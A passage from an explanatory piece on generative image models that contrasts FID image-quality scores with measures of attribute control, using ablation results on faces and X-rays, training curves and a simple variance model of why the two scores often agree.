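| Attribute model only (w = 0) | 7.2 | 0.874 | 92.53% | 8.4 | 0.894 | 72.59% |
| Both (w = 1) | 7.8 | 0.862 | 91.99% | 14.1 | 0.890 | 74.28% |

On faces, the first and last rows have nearly the same FID, but without attribute guidance the match falls from 0.862 to 0.779 and the AUC by more than five percentage points. Dombrowski and colleagues note that such a failure sharply lowers the match but changes FID only mildly. On X-rays, FID is much better without attribute guidance, but both attribute measures are better with the full system.

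The encoder that measures the match also supplied the attributes during generation, so it is not an independent check. The classifier result is better evidence because the classifier learned only from the images and their labels. The first row ranks last in the classifier results on both datasets.

Autoguidance, a rival method in the same study, steers a diffusion model away from the output of an undertrained copy of itself. On faces, it cut FID from 8.9 to 5.4 with no gain in usefulness, as the AUC stayed at 92.94%.

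FID and the attribute match also diverged during training. FID levelled off after about 52,000 steps and then got slightly worse, while the attribute match kept improving. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the last version despite its slightly higher FID. Stopping training at the best FID, a common practice, would have produced a model that follows its attributes less closely.

### Why the scores often agree

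The same cause can affect both scores. A network with too little capacity or poor training makes poor images and also learns poor codes, and blur may prevent any probe from detecting an object's shape and rotation. Better training can also improve both scores. Progressive growing, in which the networks start with small images and add finer layers later, was introduced to improve image quality. Nie and colleagues found that it also tended to raise Info-StyleGAN's MIG. Lee and colleagues found that giving more weight to the reward for recoverable codes improved ID-GAN's FID over part of the range they tried. They suspect that the frozen encoder helps the generator match real images in more meaningful features.

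A simple model shows how strong this effect can be, and when it fades. Suppose that a model's image score is Q + a and its control score is Q + b. Q is the overall quality of its training, and a and b are unrelated influences, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two scores is then

correlation = variance of Q / ( variance of Q + 1 )

If the models differ greatly in training quality, with a standard deviation of 3 for Q, the correlation between the two scores is 0.9. If they are about equally well trained, with a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.08. The two scores can therefore agree closely in comparisons of old and new methods but be almost no help in choosing between two good generators. The Isaac3D results fit this pattern, since the scores agree on every pair of a GAN and a VAE but on only a third of the pairs within each family.

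Some techniques move the scores in opposite directions, which can make their correlation negative. Increasing the condition weight in Stirling and colleagues' generator does this, for example. Their results on faces suggest that as generators improve, such choices may matter more than overall training quality.

Even a correlation of 0.9 would not make FID a test of attribute control, because the correlation would come from how the models were trained, not from what FID measures. If a researcher mixed the codes of the larger Info-StyleGAN, as in the impossibility theorem, its FID would stay at 2.19. Its MIG would also stay at 0.328 if the researcher kept the original encoder.
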